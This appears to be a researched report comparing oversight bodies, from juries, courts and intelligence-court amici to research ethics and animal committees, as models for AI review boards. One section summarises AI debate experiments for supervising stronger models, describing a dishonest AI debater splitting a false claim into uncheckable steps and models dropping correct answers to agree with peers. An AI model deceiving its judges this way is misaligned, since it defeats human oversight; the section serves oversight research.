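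*Down to the Last Strike* (Kostyshak and Sukhatme, 2025) describes the best-known study of this kind, published by the economists Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson in 2012. In two Florida counties, juries from all-white pools were 16 percentage points more likely to convict Black defendants than white ones. When the pool included at least one Black person, the gap disappeared. A Black juror in these trials is closer to an affected group's representative on an AI board than to a likely opponent, because she belonged to a group harmed by wrongful convictions but did not have a defence lawyer's role of opposing conviction.

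The gap disappeared even when the Black member of the pool did not end up on the jury, so her arguments in the jury room can't be the whole explanation. Each side may reject a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason. A prosecutor who uses one of these strikes on a Black candidate has one fewer for anyone else who seems sympathetic to the defendant, so even an all-white jury may favour the defendant more than it otherwise would have. Something similar could happen when a mayor has to negotiate with groups that distrust the police over appointments to a board, since the talks might affect who gets the other seats.

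Flanagan (2018), in *Race, Gender, and Juries*, studied felony trials in North Carolina and found that juries drawn from pools with more white men were more likely to convict Black men relative to white men. Juries drawn from pools with more Black men were more likely to acquit defendants in general. Hoekstra and Street studied two other Florida counties and found that raising the expected share of jurors of the defendant's sex by about ten percentage points reduced the conviction rate on drug charges by 18 points.

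In *Unequal Jury Representation and Its Consequences*, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2021) studied Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. People from mostly white and high-income neighbourhoods were heavily over-represented in jury pools. The study focused on 734 trials that could end in a life sentence. Black defendants were more likely to be convicted, and received longer sentences, when their jury pool happened to include more people from those neighbourhoods.

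In one simulation, jury pools that matched the county's population halved Black defendants' median sentence and cut their chance of a life sentence by 67%. This assumes that the additional jurors would behave like the people from their neighbourhoods who already serve. The court data did not record jurors' race, so the effect might come from race, income or the experience of living in a mixed neighbourhood. The simulation also changes many members of the pool at once, a much bigger change than reserving one seat.

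Kostyshak and Sukhatme tried to capture differences between jurors that don't appear in any record, such as how annoyed someone looks when a lawyer questions them. They reasoned that a defence lawyer who uses every strike probably dislikes the pool more than one who stops with one left. In a large Florida county, Black defendants whose lawyers ran out of strikes were about 19 percentage points more likely to be convicted than those whose lawyers had one left. Attributing this gap to the juries assumes that the two groups of cases don't differ on average in any other way. In most of their tests, the result barely changed when they allowed for the evidence, the charges and the lawyers' experience.

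These studies all measure whether verdicts changed, but we can't tell from them which verdicts were right. When the gap in conviction rates between Black and white defendants closes, juries have probably become fairer. But when a different jury pool acquits more defendants of every kind, as in North Carolina, some of those acquitted may be guilty.

### Why a lone member has more influence on some bodies

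Florida and Texas juries must be unanimous to convict, so a single juror with doubts can hold out until the others answer her or accept that they cannot reach a verdict. The students choosing a pilot also had to agree unanimously. Most board members lack this power. On a city board that decides by majority, five members can end the discussion before the public defender has finished explaining her objection. None of the experiments described here compared the two voting rules directly, so they don't show how much influence dissenters would keep under majority voting. Requiring unanimity on the board would give the public defender a veto, but it would also create a risk of wrongful refusals.

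The groups were also small. A dissenter made up a third of each group of students, and Florida tries most crimes before six jurors. One member of a nine-person board has more people to persuade and less time to speak. But she may not need to persuade them all. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that one person who challenges it frees others to speak, even if that person is wrong. If the technologist on the board has private doubts about the software, hearing the public defender object may prompt him to mention them.

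A dissenting judge on an appeal court has a different source of influence. Three judges normally hear a case in the US federal courts of appeals, and two can outvote the third. But the third can publish a dissent, showing the losing side and any higher court where the majority's reasoning is weak. Colleagues who want to avoid this have a reason to drop a bad argument or narrow the ruling before they issue it. The threat works because somebody with the power to reverse the decision may read the dissent.

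Minority seats for workers on company boards have had weaker effects. In many medium-sized German companies, workers elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The shareholders' representatives can outvote them, and because the board's discussions are confidential, a worker who loses a vote can't easily take the argument elsewhere. German workers' legal rights over new workplace technology come mainly from works councils, which are separate bodies. The two sides may also have disagreements that discussion can't settle. Workers can tell the other directors about unsafe machines they didn't know about, but when workers want higher wages, they are asking the other directors to give up money.

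A public defender would raise both kinds of issue. If she shows that the software confuses speakers on noisy streets, she gives her colleagues a fact that most of them would want to know, much like the student who happened to favour the right pilot. If the commander accepts her figures and still thinks the saved time is worth the errors, more discussion is unlikely to change his mind. A written dissent might then help her more. If the city had to publish it with the approval, defence lawyers could use it to question reports drafted by the software, and the council could read it before renewing the contract.

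## Does argument between two opposed sides bring a judge closer to the truth?

A public defender on a review board has one vote and whatever time the chair allows. Opponents have a much larger role in the adversarial process used by British and American courts, where the opposed parties gather and present the evidence and a neutral judge or jury decides between them. In the inquisitorial process, common in continental Europe, the judge directs the investigation. Many AI boards use neither process. The applicant supplies the evidence for approval, as a party to a lawsuit would, but nobody is responsible for supplying the evidence against it.

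In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, the legal scholar Damaska describes how witnesses give evidence in inquisitorial and adversarial trials. In an inquisitorial trial, the judge has already read a file summarising what the witnesses know. He lets each witness tell the story freely, then asks most of the questions, leaving a few for the lawyers. In an adversarial trial, each side calls its own witnesses, often after preparing them in a lawyer's office, and the other side cross-examines them while the judge mostly listens.

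The case file helps an inquisitorial judge ask good questions, but it also gives him an early theory of the case, and he may be more receptive to answers that fit it. A judge in an adversarial system can keep an open mind for longer, but she may never hear a fact that both sides prefer to leave out, and a skilled cross-examiner can make a reliable witness look unreliable. A board that reads the vendor's application before its meeting is in a similar position to the inquisitorial judge, except that one of the parties wrote its file.

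### Does hearing two sides reduce bias?

In 1972 John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested whether hearing from two opposed sides keeps a judge's expectations from biasing his decision. They asked college students to decide whether a man who used force in a tavern brawl had acted in lawful self-defence. They first biased half of the students by reading them similar cases, most of which involved unlawful force. All the students then heard 50 short statements of fact, 25 favouring each side. Some heard them from one person, and others from two people sitting behind signs that read "prosecution" and "defense".

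Among students without the bias, the number of presenters made no significant difference. Biased students were more likely to find the man guilty when one person presented everything. The gap was widest partway through, when some had heard only the incriminating facts.

Diamond and Zeisel suggest an explanation in *Book Review*, their 1977 assessment of the book that collected these experiments. People expect an advocate to be one-sided and discount what he says, but they may be less critical of a presenter who seems balanced. If so, a member who already likes police technology could be less likely to question that preference after reading a neutral staff summary of the police software than after hearing the vendor and a public defender argue the same points.

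Damaska doubted that the experiment had much to do with finding the truth. The students took the 50 statements as true, so they never had to judge a witness, and they heard something closer to lawyers' closing speeches than to evidence. The case also had no established correct verdict, so the biased students might have been right to convict. A procedure that makes judges less willing to convict will reduce false convictions, but it may increase total errors because judges will also acquit more guilty people.

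Diamond and Zeisel objected that the inquisitorial procedure used in the laboratory was sometimes a parody of the real one. In European courts, lawyers oppose each other, propose evidence, and question witnesses after the judge does. Diamond and Zeisel thought the best arrangement might lie between the adversarial and inquisitorial extremes.

People seem to find adversarial procedure fairer. In *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution*, experimenters put 111 male undergraduates through a mock trial for something the students knew they had not done. The students rated the adversarial version fairer. Diamond and Zeisel report that students in France and Germany also preferred it, which is more surprising because their own courts work differently. Diamond and Zeisel wondered whether less educated adults would agree.

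### What advocates look for and what they pass on

Defenders of adversarial procedure claim that advocates search harder because they want to win. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested this with 104 first-year law students, who investigated a tavern fight. Over five rounds, the students bought facts with points they believed would affect their pay, and each additional fact cost more than the last. Half of them worked for a client and earned more if the client won. The other half had to help the judge reach a fair decision. The experimenters also set the share of favourable facts each student found at 25%, 50% or 75%.

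The clients' lawyers searched harder than the neutral lawyers only when the facts were against them. When 25% of the facts favored their side, they bought about 26 facts on average, while the neutral lawyers bought about 20. When 50% or 75% did, the difference was not significant. In their reports to the judge, the clients' lawyers left out nearly everything that hurt their client, while the neutral lawyers passed on a representative selection.

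The table shows how this affected the evidence that reached the judge. Each figure is the approximate share of facts favouring one of the two parties.

| Share in the facts the lawyers found | Two neutral lawyers | A lawyer for this party and a neutral one | A lawyer for each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

The number of facts each side bought explains most of the last column. When two partisans met, the one with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average, of which a quarter, or about 7, were worth presenting. The one with the stronger case bought only 17, of which about 13 were worth presenting. The weaker side therefore had about 7 of the 20 facts worth presenting, or 35%, close to the 36% that the judge received. If both had bought the same number, the judge would have received the true 25%.

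A board of neutral specialists reviewing a vendor's application is closest to the third column, where the vendor's case looks stronger than it is, whatever the facts are. Adding a public defender moves the board to the last column. If the facts are evenly balanced, she corrects this bias. If 75% of them favour the software, she lowers the favourable share that the board hears from 88% to 64%, which is nearly as far from the truth in the other direction. Lind and colleagues saw a benefit in favouring the weaker side, because the first facts that investigators find may be unrepresentative. When those facts are representative, though, the stronger side looks weaker than it is.

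The judge received between 18 and 20 different facts under every arrangement, so opposition changed the mix of evidence without adding to it. Diamond and Zeisel also pointed out that each student had only one case. A busy public defender has many, and might give up on a strong application and work on something she could win.

Arguing for a side can also change what advocates sincerely believe. Spamann (2024) gave law students a side to argue in a case and then asked them to predict the outcome, and their predictions leaned towards that side. Reminding them that they were now neutral observers had no detectable effect. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), an article in a law and social science journal, argues that an adversarial role also distorts how people interpret evidence.

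Experts can also be swayed by which side they think hired them. UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* describes a study in which researchers trained experts to score the files of sexual offenders, then paid them to score cases. All the experts got the same four files, but those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. A board that sends police software to an outside laboratory could avoid some of this bias by not telling the testers whether the vendor or the public defender had asked for the test.

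### Finding a fact that one side is hiding

In the experiments of the 1970s, both lawyers had access to the same facts. But in 2000 Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues published an experiment in which one party, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose and held the information that would discredit him. In the adversarial version, the two parties did all the questioning and a referee stayed silent until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses.

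The inquisitorial referee uncovered the damaging information more often, and decided more accurately, when only Mr. Wrong knew anything about it. The result reversed when his opponent, "Mr. Right", had a clue about what the information was. An opponent who knows roughly what to ask for can press harder than a referee, but one without a clue won't know what to look for. If the public defender learns that the vendor tested its software beside busy roads, she can demand the results, but if she doesn't know about the tests, the board may do better to send a technologist with authority to search the vendor's files.

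Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that when the hidden fact never came out, inquisitorial referees were more accurate than adversarial ones. One theory had predicted the opposite, because adversarial referees could draw conclusions from the better-informed side's silence. Adversarial referees were more inclined to split the disputed money equally, as the theory of paid advocates predicts.

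### What a well-resourced opponent achieves

Philadelphia offers unusually good evidence on how much an opponent's resources matter. From April 1993, the city's public defenders took every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer, and judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. A clerk applied this rota mechanically, so neither kind of lawyer should have received easier cases. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) used the rota to study 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

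But many defendants later changed lawyers, sometimes because the public defenders had a conflict of interest. By the formal arraignment, 59.2% of those assigned to public defenders had one, as did 15.5% of those assigned to private lawyers. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared defendants by their original assignment under the rota. Life sentences went to 26.2% of those assigned to private lawyers and 19.5% of those assigned to public defenders, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. Because assignment to a public defender raised the chance of having one by only 43.7 points, the estimated effect of having one is a reduction of 6.7/0.437, or about 15 points, in the chance of a life sentence. After adjustment for the defendant and the charges, the estimated reduction is 16 points, or 62%.

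Public defenders also reduced their clients' expected time in prison by 24%. The estimated 19% fall in murder convictions is less certain. It was not statistically significant without the adjustments, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing many outcomes. The chance of being convicted of at least one charge did not change significantly.

The public defenders worked in pairs, with investigators, and had their own budget for expert witnesses. Private lawyers received a flat $2,000 for preparing a case that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each further day in court, and had to ask a judge for money to hire experts. They also relied on judges for future appointments. Some of the lawyers and judges whom Anderson and Heaton interviewed thought this discouraged private lawyers from making trouble. A public defender who needed the mayor's approval to keep her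 seat on an AI board might feel similar pressure.

Much of the benefit probably came before trial. Having a public defender made a client 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, and Anderson and Heaton suggest that many clients avoided a life sentence by admitting a lesser charge. The public defenders had spent enough time with their clients to win their trust. On an AI board, the equivalent would be negotiating conditions with the vendor before the meeting.

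Anderson had worked for the same public defenders' organisation until 2004, though the rota leaves less room for an author's sympathies to affect the result. As with the jury studies, nobody knows which sentences were correct. The findings show that a better-equipped opponent changes outcomes even when the stakes are very high. That is some reason to doubt that an unpaid volunteer with a seat and no staff would achieve much.

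### Opposition in a secret court

An AI board may have to meet in private to protect trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. The nearest legal equivalent is the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which considers government requests for intelligence surveillance. The targets do not know about the hearing, so for decades the court normally heard only the government. In 2015 Congress provided for a panel of outside advisers, known as amici curiae.

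Under that law, the court must appoint an amicus when it thinks a request raises a novel or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. Congress also required an annual count of appointments, which appears with the names of everyone appointed in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The report for 2024 lists seven appointments by the court and its appeal court, involving five people. The government submitted 352 applications that year. Two people appointed to the same matter count as two appointments, so amici took part in at most seven matters.

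The court refused none of the 352 applications outright. It refused 15 in part and modified the government's proposed orders in 69 others. The low refusal rate is weak evidence that the court approves everything, because the government sometimes rewrites an application after the judges raise concerns, and the figures omit those changes. They do show that most applications went through without an outside adviser.

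Amici have won some arguments. In 2018 they challenged the FBI's rules for searching intercepted communications for information about Americans, and the court agreed with them in part. The appeal court upheld the ruling on record-keeping in 2019, and the FBI had to keep track of which searches concerned Americans. An amicus had raised related objections to FBI searches in 2015, but the court approved the programme.

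An amicus is not always a likely opponent. Her job is to assist the court, and one of the five people appointed in 2024, David Kris, had run the Justice Department's national security division. She sees the material the court considers relevant and has no client who can correct the government's facts, and the 2015 law gave her no right of appeal. The court also decides whether a question is novel enough to need her. If a board called in an opponent only when it saw a difficulty, it would exclude her from cases where it had missed one, which is where she could be most useful.

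In April 2024, Congress partly addressed this by requiring the court to appoint an amicus when it reviews the rules for a large programme of surveillance without individual warrants, unless the court finds that an appointment would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The court made no such finding in 2024.

Since 1997, British lawyers with security clearance, called special advocates, have acted for people facing deportation on the basis of secret evidence. Parliament later extended the system to other kinds of case. A special advocate can talk freely with the person before reading the secret material, but afterwards generally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with him. If the file places him at a meeting on a day when he was in hospital, the advocate may have no way to discover the error, because asking him where he was would reveal the allegation. In 2009 Britain's highest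 court ruled, in a case about restrictions on terrorism suspects, that suspects must learn enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

A confidentiality agreement could put a public defender on an AI board in a similar position. She might read that the software failed on certain accents but be unable to ask her clients whether they had seen such errors, or to ask an engineer whether the vendor's explanation made sense. Clearing one engineer to read the same file would solve part of the problem.

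### When AI models argue before a weaker judge

AI researchers have tested debate between opposing sides as a way for people to supervise systems that have more knowledge than they do. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. A weaker AI model acting as judge improved from 48% to 76%.

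Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on more kinds of question. AI judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who argued for an answer chosen at random. They also did better than judges who answered alone when the debaters had read something that the judge had not. The results were mixed on mathematics, logic and similar problems, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. These results are encouraging for debate about a vendor's unpublished tests, but less so for debate about questions that the board finds hard even when it has all the facts.

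In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues studied bias by asking people with existing beliefs about COVID-19 to judge disputed factual claims about it. The judges were more accurate after two AI systems argued opposite sides than after a single AI system advised them. Debate helped sceptics less than it helped people who started with mainstream views, although the sceptics had more to correct.

Discussion without fixed sides can make answers less accurate. In 2025, Andrea Wynn and colleagues had groups of AI models answer a question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Models often gave up a correct answer to agree with the others, and accuracy sometimes fell as the discussion went on. A model told to defend its answer has less opportunity to do this, but it will also defend a wrong answer.

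Debate can also fail when an argument is too long to check. A dishonest debater may divide a false claim into so many steps that an honest opponent can tell the conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake. A public defender could have the same trouble with a vendor's thousand-page safety report. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in 2025. One model breaks the claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so it can cast doubt on the whole claim without locating the exact flaw. They proved that an honest debater can win under these rules without far more computing power than its opponent, provided the argument does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

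## What have outside members achieved on research ethics committees?

A committee that approves medical research resembles an AI review board more than a court does. It meets regularly, decides by vote, and relies mostly on documents from the people seeking approval. In the United States, these committees are called institutional review boards (IRBs), and they must approve most federally funded or regulated research on people. Every IRB must include an outsider, and researchers have recorded and interviewed some of these outsiders. A few countries have gone further by giving opponents of animal experiments seats on the committees that review them.

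### Who has to sit on an IRB

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an IRB can approve a study, refuse it, or require changes first. It checks that the risks to participants are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that the researchers will ask for informed consent. University officials can stop a study that the IRB has approved, but they can't approve one that it has refused. This gives the IRB a veto, which *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites as a precedent for vetoes over military uses of AI. An individual member can't veto a study, because approval takes only a majority of the members at the meeting.

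An IRB needs at least five members. At least one must have mainly non-scientific concerns, and at least one must have no tie to the institution, either directly or through close family. A federal office has ruled that one person can fill both places, but Klitzman, in *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, thinks officials should reconsider that ruling. A non-scientist must be present for the committee to vote, but the unaffiliated member need not be. A hospital could therefore meet the attendance rule with its own chaplain and no outside member present.

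The seats for a non-scientist and an unaffiliated member are not reserved for opponents of the research. The non-scientist may admire the research, and the unaffiliated member is only independent, like the criminology professor on the police board.

Prisoners come closer to having a seat of their own. When an IRB reviews research on them, eCFR's *Composition of Institutional Review Boards where prisoners are involved* (1978) requires at least one member to be a prisoner or a suitably experienced prisoner representative. Most of the other members must have no association with the prison. An IRB that regularly reviews research on children or other vulnerable groups only has to consider including someone with experience of working with them.

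AAHRPP, which accredits American research-protection programmes, expects the prisoner representative to take an active part in reviewing a study. According to its *Review of Research involving Prisoners and the Role of the Prisoner Representative* (2012), the representative votes, receives the same papers as the lead reviewer, and presents a review to the meeting. If the representative is absent, the committee can't consider the study.

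The prisoner representative also has some control over which studies are approved without a meeting. An IRB's chair can approve a low-risk study this way, or ask an experienced member to do it, and the other members may hear about it only afterwards. If the study involves contact with prisoners, the accreditor expects the prisoner representative to agree first that the risk is minimal. A public defender with a similar power could stop the chair from approving the police software alone, though she could not block it.

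A prisoner representative will not necessarily oppose the research, since prisoners may want the treatment a trial offers. One expert in Relias Media's *Improving prisoner research now* recommends recruiting people who have campaigned against the death penalty. Such campaigners would probably distrust prisons, but not necessarily medicine.

The federal rules bar IRB members from reviewing a project in which they have a conflicting interest, except to provide information. But the rules let prisoners on the board vote on prison research, so belonging to the affected group evidently doesn't count as a conflict. A city could likewise let a public defender review software despite her duty to people it might harm, but disqualify her if she had a consulting contract with a rival vendor.

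Who gets represented also depends on how the rules define the group. The federal definition of a prisoner covers people confined in a penal institution. The National Academies' *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners* (2007) called for extending oversight to people under supervision in community placements. In *Protecting Prisoners From Harmful Research*, Mobley, Henry and Plemmons (2007) raised a more basic doubt about whether "being heard" is enough.

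### What community members do in meetings

IRBs often call their non-scientist and unaffiliated members "community members". For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012), Lidz, Simon and colleagues taped 17 meetings that community members attended at large medical research centres. They also interviewed 15 of these members and 152 other members and staff.

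An IRB usually asks one or more members to read an application closely and lead the discussion. Community members were seldom the main reviewer and were hesitant to take that role. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than other members in those roles. They played a much larger part when they had no assignment, and then they concentrated on what the consent form told participants. When they were reviewers, they were more likely than others to raise confidentiality. Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members provided a non-scientific view of the study more than they represented a community.

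Speaking more than other members who are not assigned to review an application is a small achievement. *The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) found that chairs and primary reviewers contributed substantially to discussions in meetings at eight leading medical centres, while everyone else said little. So it may matter a good deal whether the chair of an AI board ever asks the public defender to lead the review of an application. If the technologist always presents the police software, the public defender will spend the meeting responding to his account of it.

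Outside members emphasise their work on consent forms. In *The roles and experiences of nonaffiliated and non-scientist members* (Sengupta and Lo, 2003), 94% of the 32 members surveyed said that simplifying these forms was their main contribution. In *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, nearly three-quarters of the non-scientists surveyed at the National Institutes of Health considered reviewing the consent document their primary duty.

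A clearer consent form can protect a research participant because he can read about the risk and decline, but someone under arrest can't decline to have software draft the report about him. A public defender on an AI board would therefore achieve less for the people affected if she spent most of her effort on the wording of public notices, as community members do on consent forms.

Klitzman interviewed 46 people from 34 institutions, most of them chairs and administrators, between 2007 and 2009. The interviewees were often unsure who community members should be and whom, if anyone, they represented. One IRB had a malpractice lawyer and a retired research director. Another had its own former administrator, who now worked for a company whose studies that IRB reviewed. But one interviewee's IRB had also had lawyers from the juvenile public defenders' office, whom the interviewee called "genuine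 advocates for people in their community". The interview doesn't show whether these lawyers changed any studies. Only one of the 46 was recruited as a non-scientific member, so Klitzman mostly learned how others saw the role.

Almost anyone can count as a community member, even a career scientist. *Community Member's Perspective* (Butcher, 2020) describes how a retired professor joined an IRB as a community member after more than 50 years as a research scientist, some of them at the same institution. He regarded his scientific background as an advantage. It may well have helped him find flaws, but it also meant that the public's seat went to someone who had spent his career as a researcher, like the applicants.

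This is partly a result of how IRBs recruit. Nicholls, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross Sectional Survey of Recruitment Practices, Supports, and Perceived Roles*, analysed 76 responses from people familiar with recruitment. IRBs most often found unaffiliated members through referrals from existing members. Such referrals are unlikely to lead a board to its sharpest critics. Almost half of the respondents reported trouble finding unaffiliated members, and more than three-quarters reported giving them no more training than other members.

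Community members can also end up helping applicants. One chair told Klitzman about clergy on the IRB who recommended studies to their congregations and helped recruit participants. The chair was pleased, but Klitzman pointed out that this was not the purpose of the rules and could create a conflict of interest.

In Sengupta and Lo's survey, 88% of the lay members had occasionally felt intimidated or disrespected by the scientists. A lack of schooling doesn't explain this, since about 72% held advanced degrees. Still, 94% described their experience as positive, according to Relias Media's *IRBs’ lay members want more education, respect*.

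Some committees defer to outside members. One chair told Klitzman that his IRB gave extra weight to community members when deciding whether to postpone a study, and would postpone it if the consent form was unclear. The doctors knew that they couldn't read the form as a layperson would. A public defender on an AI review board might get similar deference on how prosecutors use police reports, because her colleagues know they don't understand this. She might get less on error rates, because the technologists think they already understand them.

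### Utah's committee with a community majority

Adding more outside members is one way to keep scientists from dominating them. The National Academies note that two national advisory bodies have recommended that public members make up at least a quarter of an IRB, which would mean three on a board of nine. The University of Utah went much further in January 2022 with Panel C, a committee with only two scientists among its ten members. The others had ties to Black, Latino, Pacific Islander and LGBTQ+ communities, or worked with groups such as refugees and prisoners.

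*Bringing the IRB to the People and the People to the IRB* (Johnson, 2024), a presentation by the University of Utah's IRB director, explains that Panel C was meant to give community members more than an advisory role. The panel reviewed studies as any IRB would and advised the university on including Spanish speakers in research. AAHRPP's *University of Utah IRB* describes a study that involved risky surgery on healthy people. The researchers weren't sure how to explain it to participants, so they asked to present it to Panel C and changed the consent wording afterwards.

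Johnson lists "better IRB reviews" and "better research" among the benefits without measuring either. The university could have compared Panel C's decisions with an ordinary panel's on the same applications, but scientists and staff instead chose studies for Panel C that seemed to suit community review. The surgery case shows that the panel could help researchers who wanted its advice. Reviewing an application whose sponsors would rather have avoided the panel would be a harder test.

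A community majority did not mean opposition, either. One community member on a Utah IRB told the University of Utah that she and her fellow reviewers weren't trying to block studies. "I really want them to succeed," she said.

The university has since closed the panel. The University of Utah IRB's *Community Review Panel Update* explains that community input has the most effect early, and that by the time of IRB review it is often too late for researchers to use it. The update doesn't mention cost, although starting the panel had required stipends and half a staff position.

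Timing is a bigger problem when a city buys its software. By the time a city board sees Draft One, Axon has already decided not to keep first drafts, and one city may be too small a customer to change that. A public defender would have more influence while the vendor was still designing the product, as AIDS activists did when they joined committees that planned drug trials. The vendor could ignore her at that stage because she would have no approval to withhold, but the prospect of a later vote would give it a reason to listen.

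### Why nobody knows whether participants are safer

Few studies of IRBs measure harm to participants, and none of those described here tested whether outside members reduced it. *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, a 2020 article on measuring the quality of IRBs, warns that an attendance record doesn't show whether a member had a voice. It suggests examining minutes or recordings and asking members whether they feel heard. That would reveal more about participation but not about harm, because a committee can listen to every member and still approve a dangerous trial.

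It is hard to study whether outside members reduce harm to participants, because serious injuries are rare. If one participant in 1,000 suffered a serious injury, and better outside members cut that rate by a fifth, researchers would need about 350,000 participants under each kind of committee to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They also lack an obvious comparison group, because every IRB under the federal rules must have an unaffiliated member.

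Errors in police reports would be easier to study. If the software misattributed speech in 2% of reports, and conditions set by a public defender on the board cut that by a fifth, researchers could detect the change with about 17,000 reports from each kind of board. That number is still optimistic because reports from the same city resemble each other, so a proper study would need many cities. Someone would also have to check the reports against the recordings.

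Committees vary so much that comparing a few of them would reveal little. In a study published in 2001, the psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog tested this with American committees that review animal experiments. They took 150 recent applications from 50 randomly chosen committees, removed the names, and sent each application to a second committee. The two committees agreed no more often than chance would predict. If one city's board approved the police software and another board with a public defender refused it, her presence might not explain the difference.

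### Opponents on animal research committees

Animals can't consent to research or sit on the committee that reviews it, so someone else has to raise any objection. US law requires an animal research committee to include a veterinarian and an unaffiliated person to represent the community's interest in the proper care and treatment of animals. That person may have no objection to animal research. In 2012 Lawrence Hansen, Justin Goodman and Alka Chandna found that animal researchers made up about two-thirds of committee members at leading American institutions. Goodman and Chandna worked for PETA, an animal-rights group, but bias matters less in a count of members than in a judgement of the committees' decisions.

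Sweden gives declared opponents of animal experiments a vote on the regional committees that review them. A legally trained person chairs each committee. Half of the ordinary members are researchers or people who work with laboratory animals, and the other half are laypeople. Animal protection groups nominate some of the laypeople. These nominees are a minority, so they can't stop an experiment unless other members join them.

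Swedish committees have refused few applications outright and have more often asked for changes. Jann Hau and colleagues studied the committees' decisions and called their influence "refining". An animal may get better pain relief or a better cage as a result. But we can't credit all the changes to the animal protection nominees, since a veterinarian or a researcher could ask for the same things.

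A low refusal rate doesn't show that the opponents failed, because researchers who expect a hostile question may design a milder experiment or never apply. But a committee that approved everything without looking closely would have a similar record.

Malin Ideland's interviews with Swedish committee members, published in 2009, suggest why opponents win some kinds of argument more easily than others. One member thought the important ethical problem was that mice lacked interesting cages. Another objected to rules that held back research, and a third believed that animals had a right not to be used for human purposes. A committee can satisfy the first member by improving the cages, but it can satisfy the third only by refusing the research. Ideland also found that hierarchies among members and each committee's habits shaped the meetings.

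The third member is in the position EFF would be in on a police technology board. She can vote against every application and be outvoted, or bargain for a less painful experiment and have her group's name attached to the approval.

In 2007 Catherine Schuppli and David Fraser reported on interviews with 28 members of animal research committees at four universities in western Canada. They found that the large number of scientists and institutional staff, and an atmosphere that intimidated community members, could bias committees towards the institution's interests. Some of the supposed community members also had ties to the university.

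Having opponents on a committee doesn't guarantee that it does its job. In 2021 Svea Jörgensen and colleagues examined 18 Swedish applications for animal experiments and the decisions on them. Most of the decisions lacked the weighing of harms and benefits that the law required. None explained how the committee had assessed whether the researchers could replace the animals, use fewer of them or reduce their suffering. The committees may have discussed these questions without writing anything down. But Jörgensen and colleagues also blamed the application form, which didn't cover all the information the law required. An AI board could make the same mistake by asking vendors for an overall error rate but not for the results on noisy streets.

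### The right of appeal in Zurich

Opponents have had a stronger power in the Swiss canton of Zurich, where a commission advises the veterinary office that decides whether to license animal experiments. Animal protection groups have nominated three of the commission's 11 members. Cantonal law has allowed the commission, or any three members together, to appeal against an approval, so the three nominees could take a case to an outside authority without persuading any of the other eight.

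In its best-known appeals, the commission challenged the veterinary office's 2006 approval of two experiments on macaques' brains at Zurich's universities. Switzerland's highest court ruled against the experiments in 2009. The judges considered the burden on the animals too great for benefits that were uncertain and distant.

In that case the commission itself appealed, so the opponents must have had allies. A later case better shows what a minority can do alone. The veterinary office approved another macaque experiment in 2014, and three commission members appealed. The canton's administrative court rejected their appeal in 2017, and the research could go ahead.

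The minority obtained a judge's review and a delay of about three years, but no refusal. If the court was right, the delay was a drawback of giving opponents this power. The power may also have benefits that court records don't show. An official who knows that three members can appeal has a reason to write a careful decision, as judges do when a colleague threatens to dissent. We can't tell from two disputes how often that happened.

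In Sweden, a researcher can appeal a refusal to a national committee, but members who voted to refuse an application cannot appeal its approval. This gives a committee that wants to avoid appeals an incentive to approve applications. Zurich's rule partly corrects that imbalance.

A city could adopt something similar by letting any three members of its AI board refer an approval to the council or a judge for review. One public defender would then need the support of two colleagues instead of four. This would work best where the law specifies what the board must find. Zurich's judges could review whether the expected knowledge justified the harm to the monkeys because Swiss law required that comparison. A judge could apply the test in Berkeley's surveillance ordinance, which weighs benefits against costs, in a similar way. If a city only told its board to "consider" the risks, a judge would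 have little to examine.

### Harm to people outside the study

An IRB protects identifiable people who take part in a study. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the IRB should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, among the risks it reviews. If researchers wanted to test report-writing software on police officers, the IRB would ask whether the trial could harm the officers. It would not consider what might happen to defendants if the trial succeeded and every department in the state bought the software.

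Those defendants would be the main concern of an AI board, so a city that copied the IRB's membership rules should not copy this limit. The limit would prevent the public defender from discussing the people she was there to protect.

Some researchers want ethics committees to look beyond individual participants too. *Expanding Ethics Review Processes to Include Community-Level Protections* (Key, 2018) argues for a community ethics review alongside the IRB's in Flint, Michigan, where contaminated water left residents distrustful of scientists and government. The community review would examine the risks and benefits for the city as a whole. Researchers could get every participant's consent and still publish something that harmed a neighbourhood's reputation, affecting residents who never took part.

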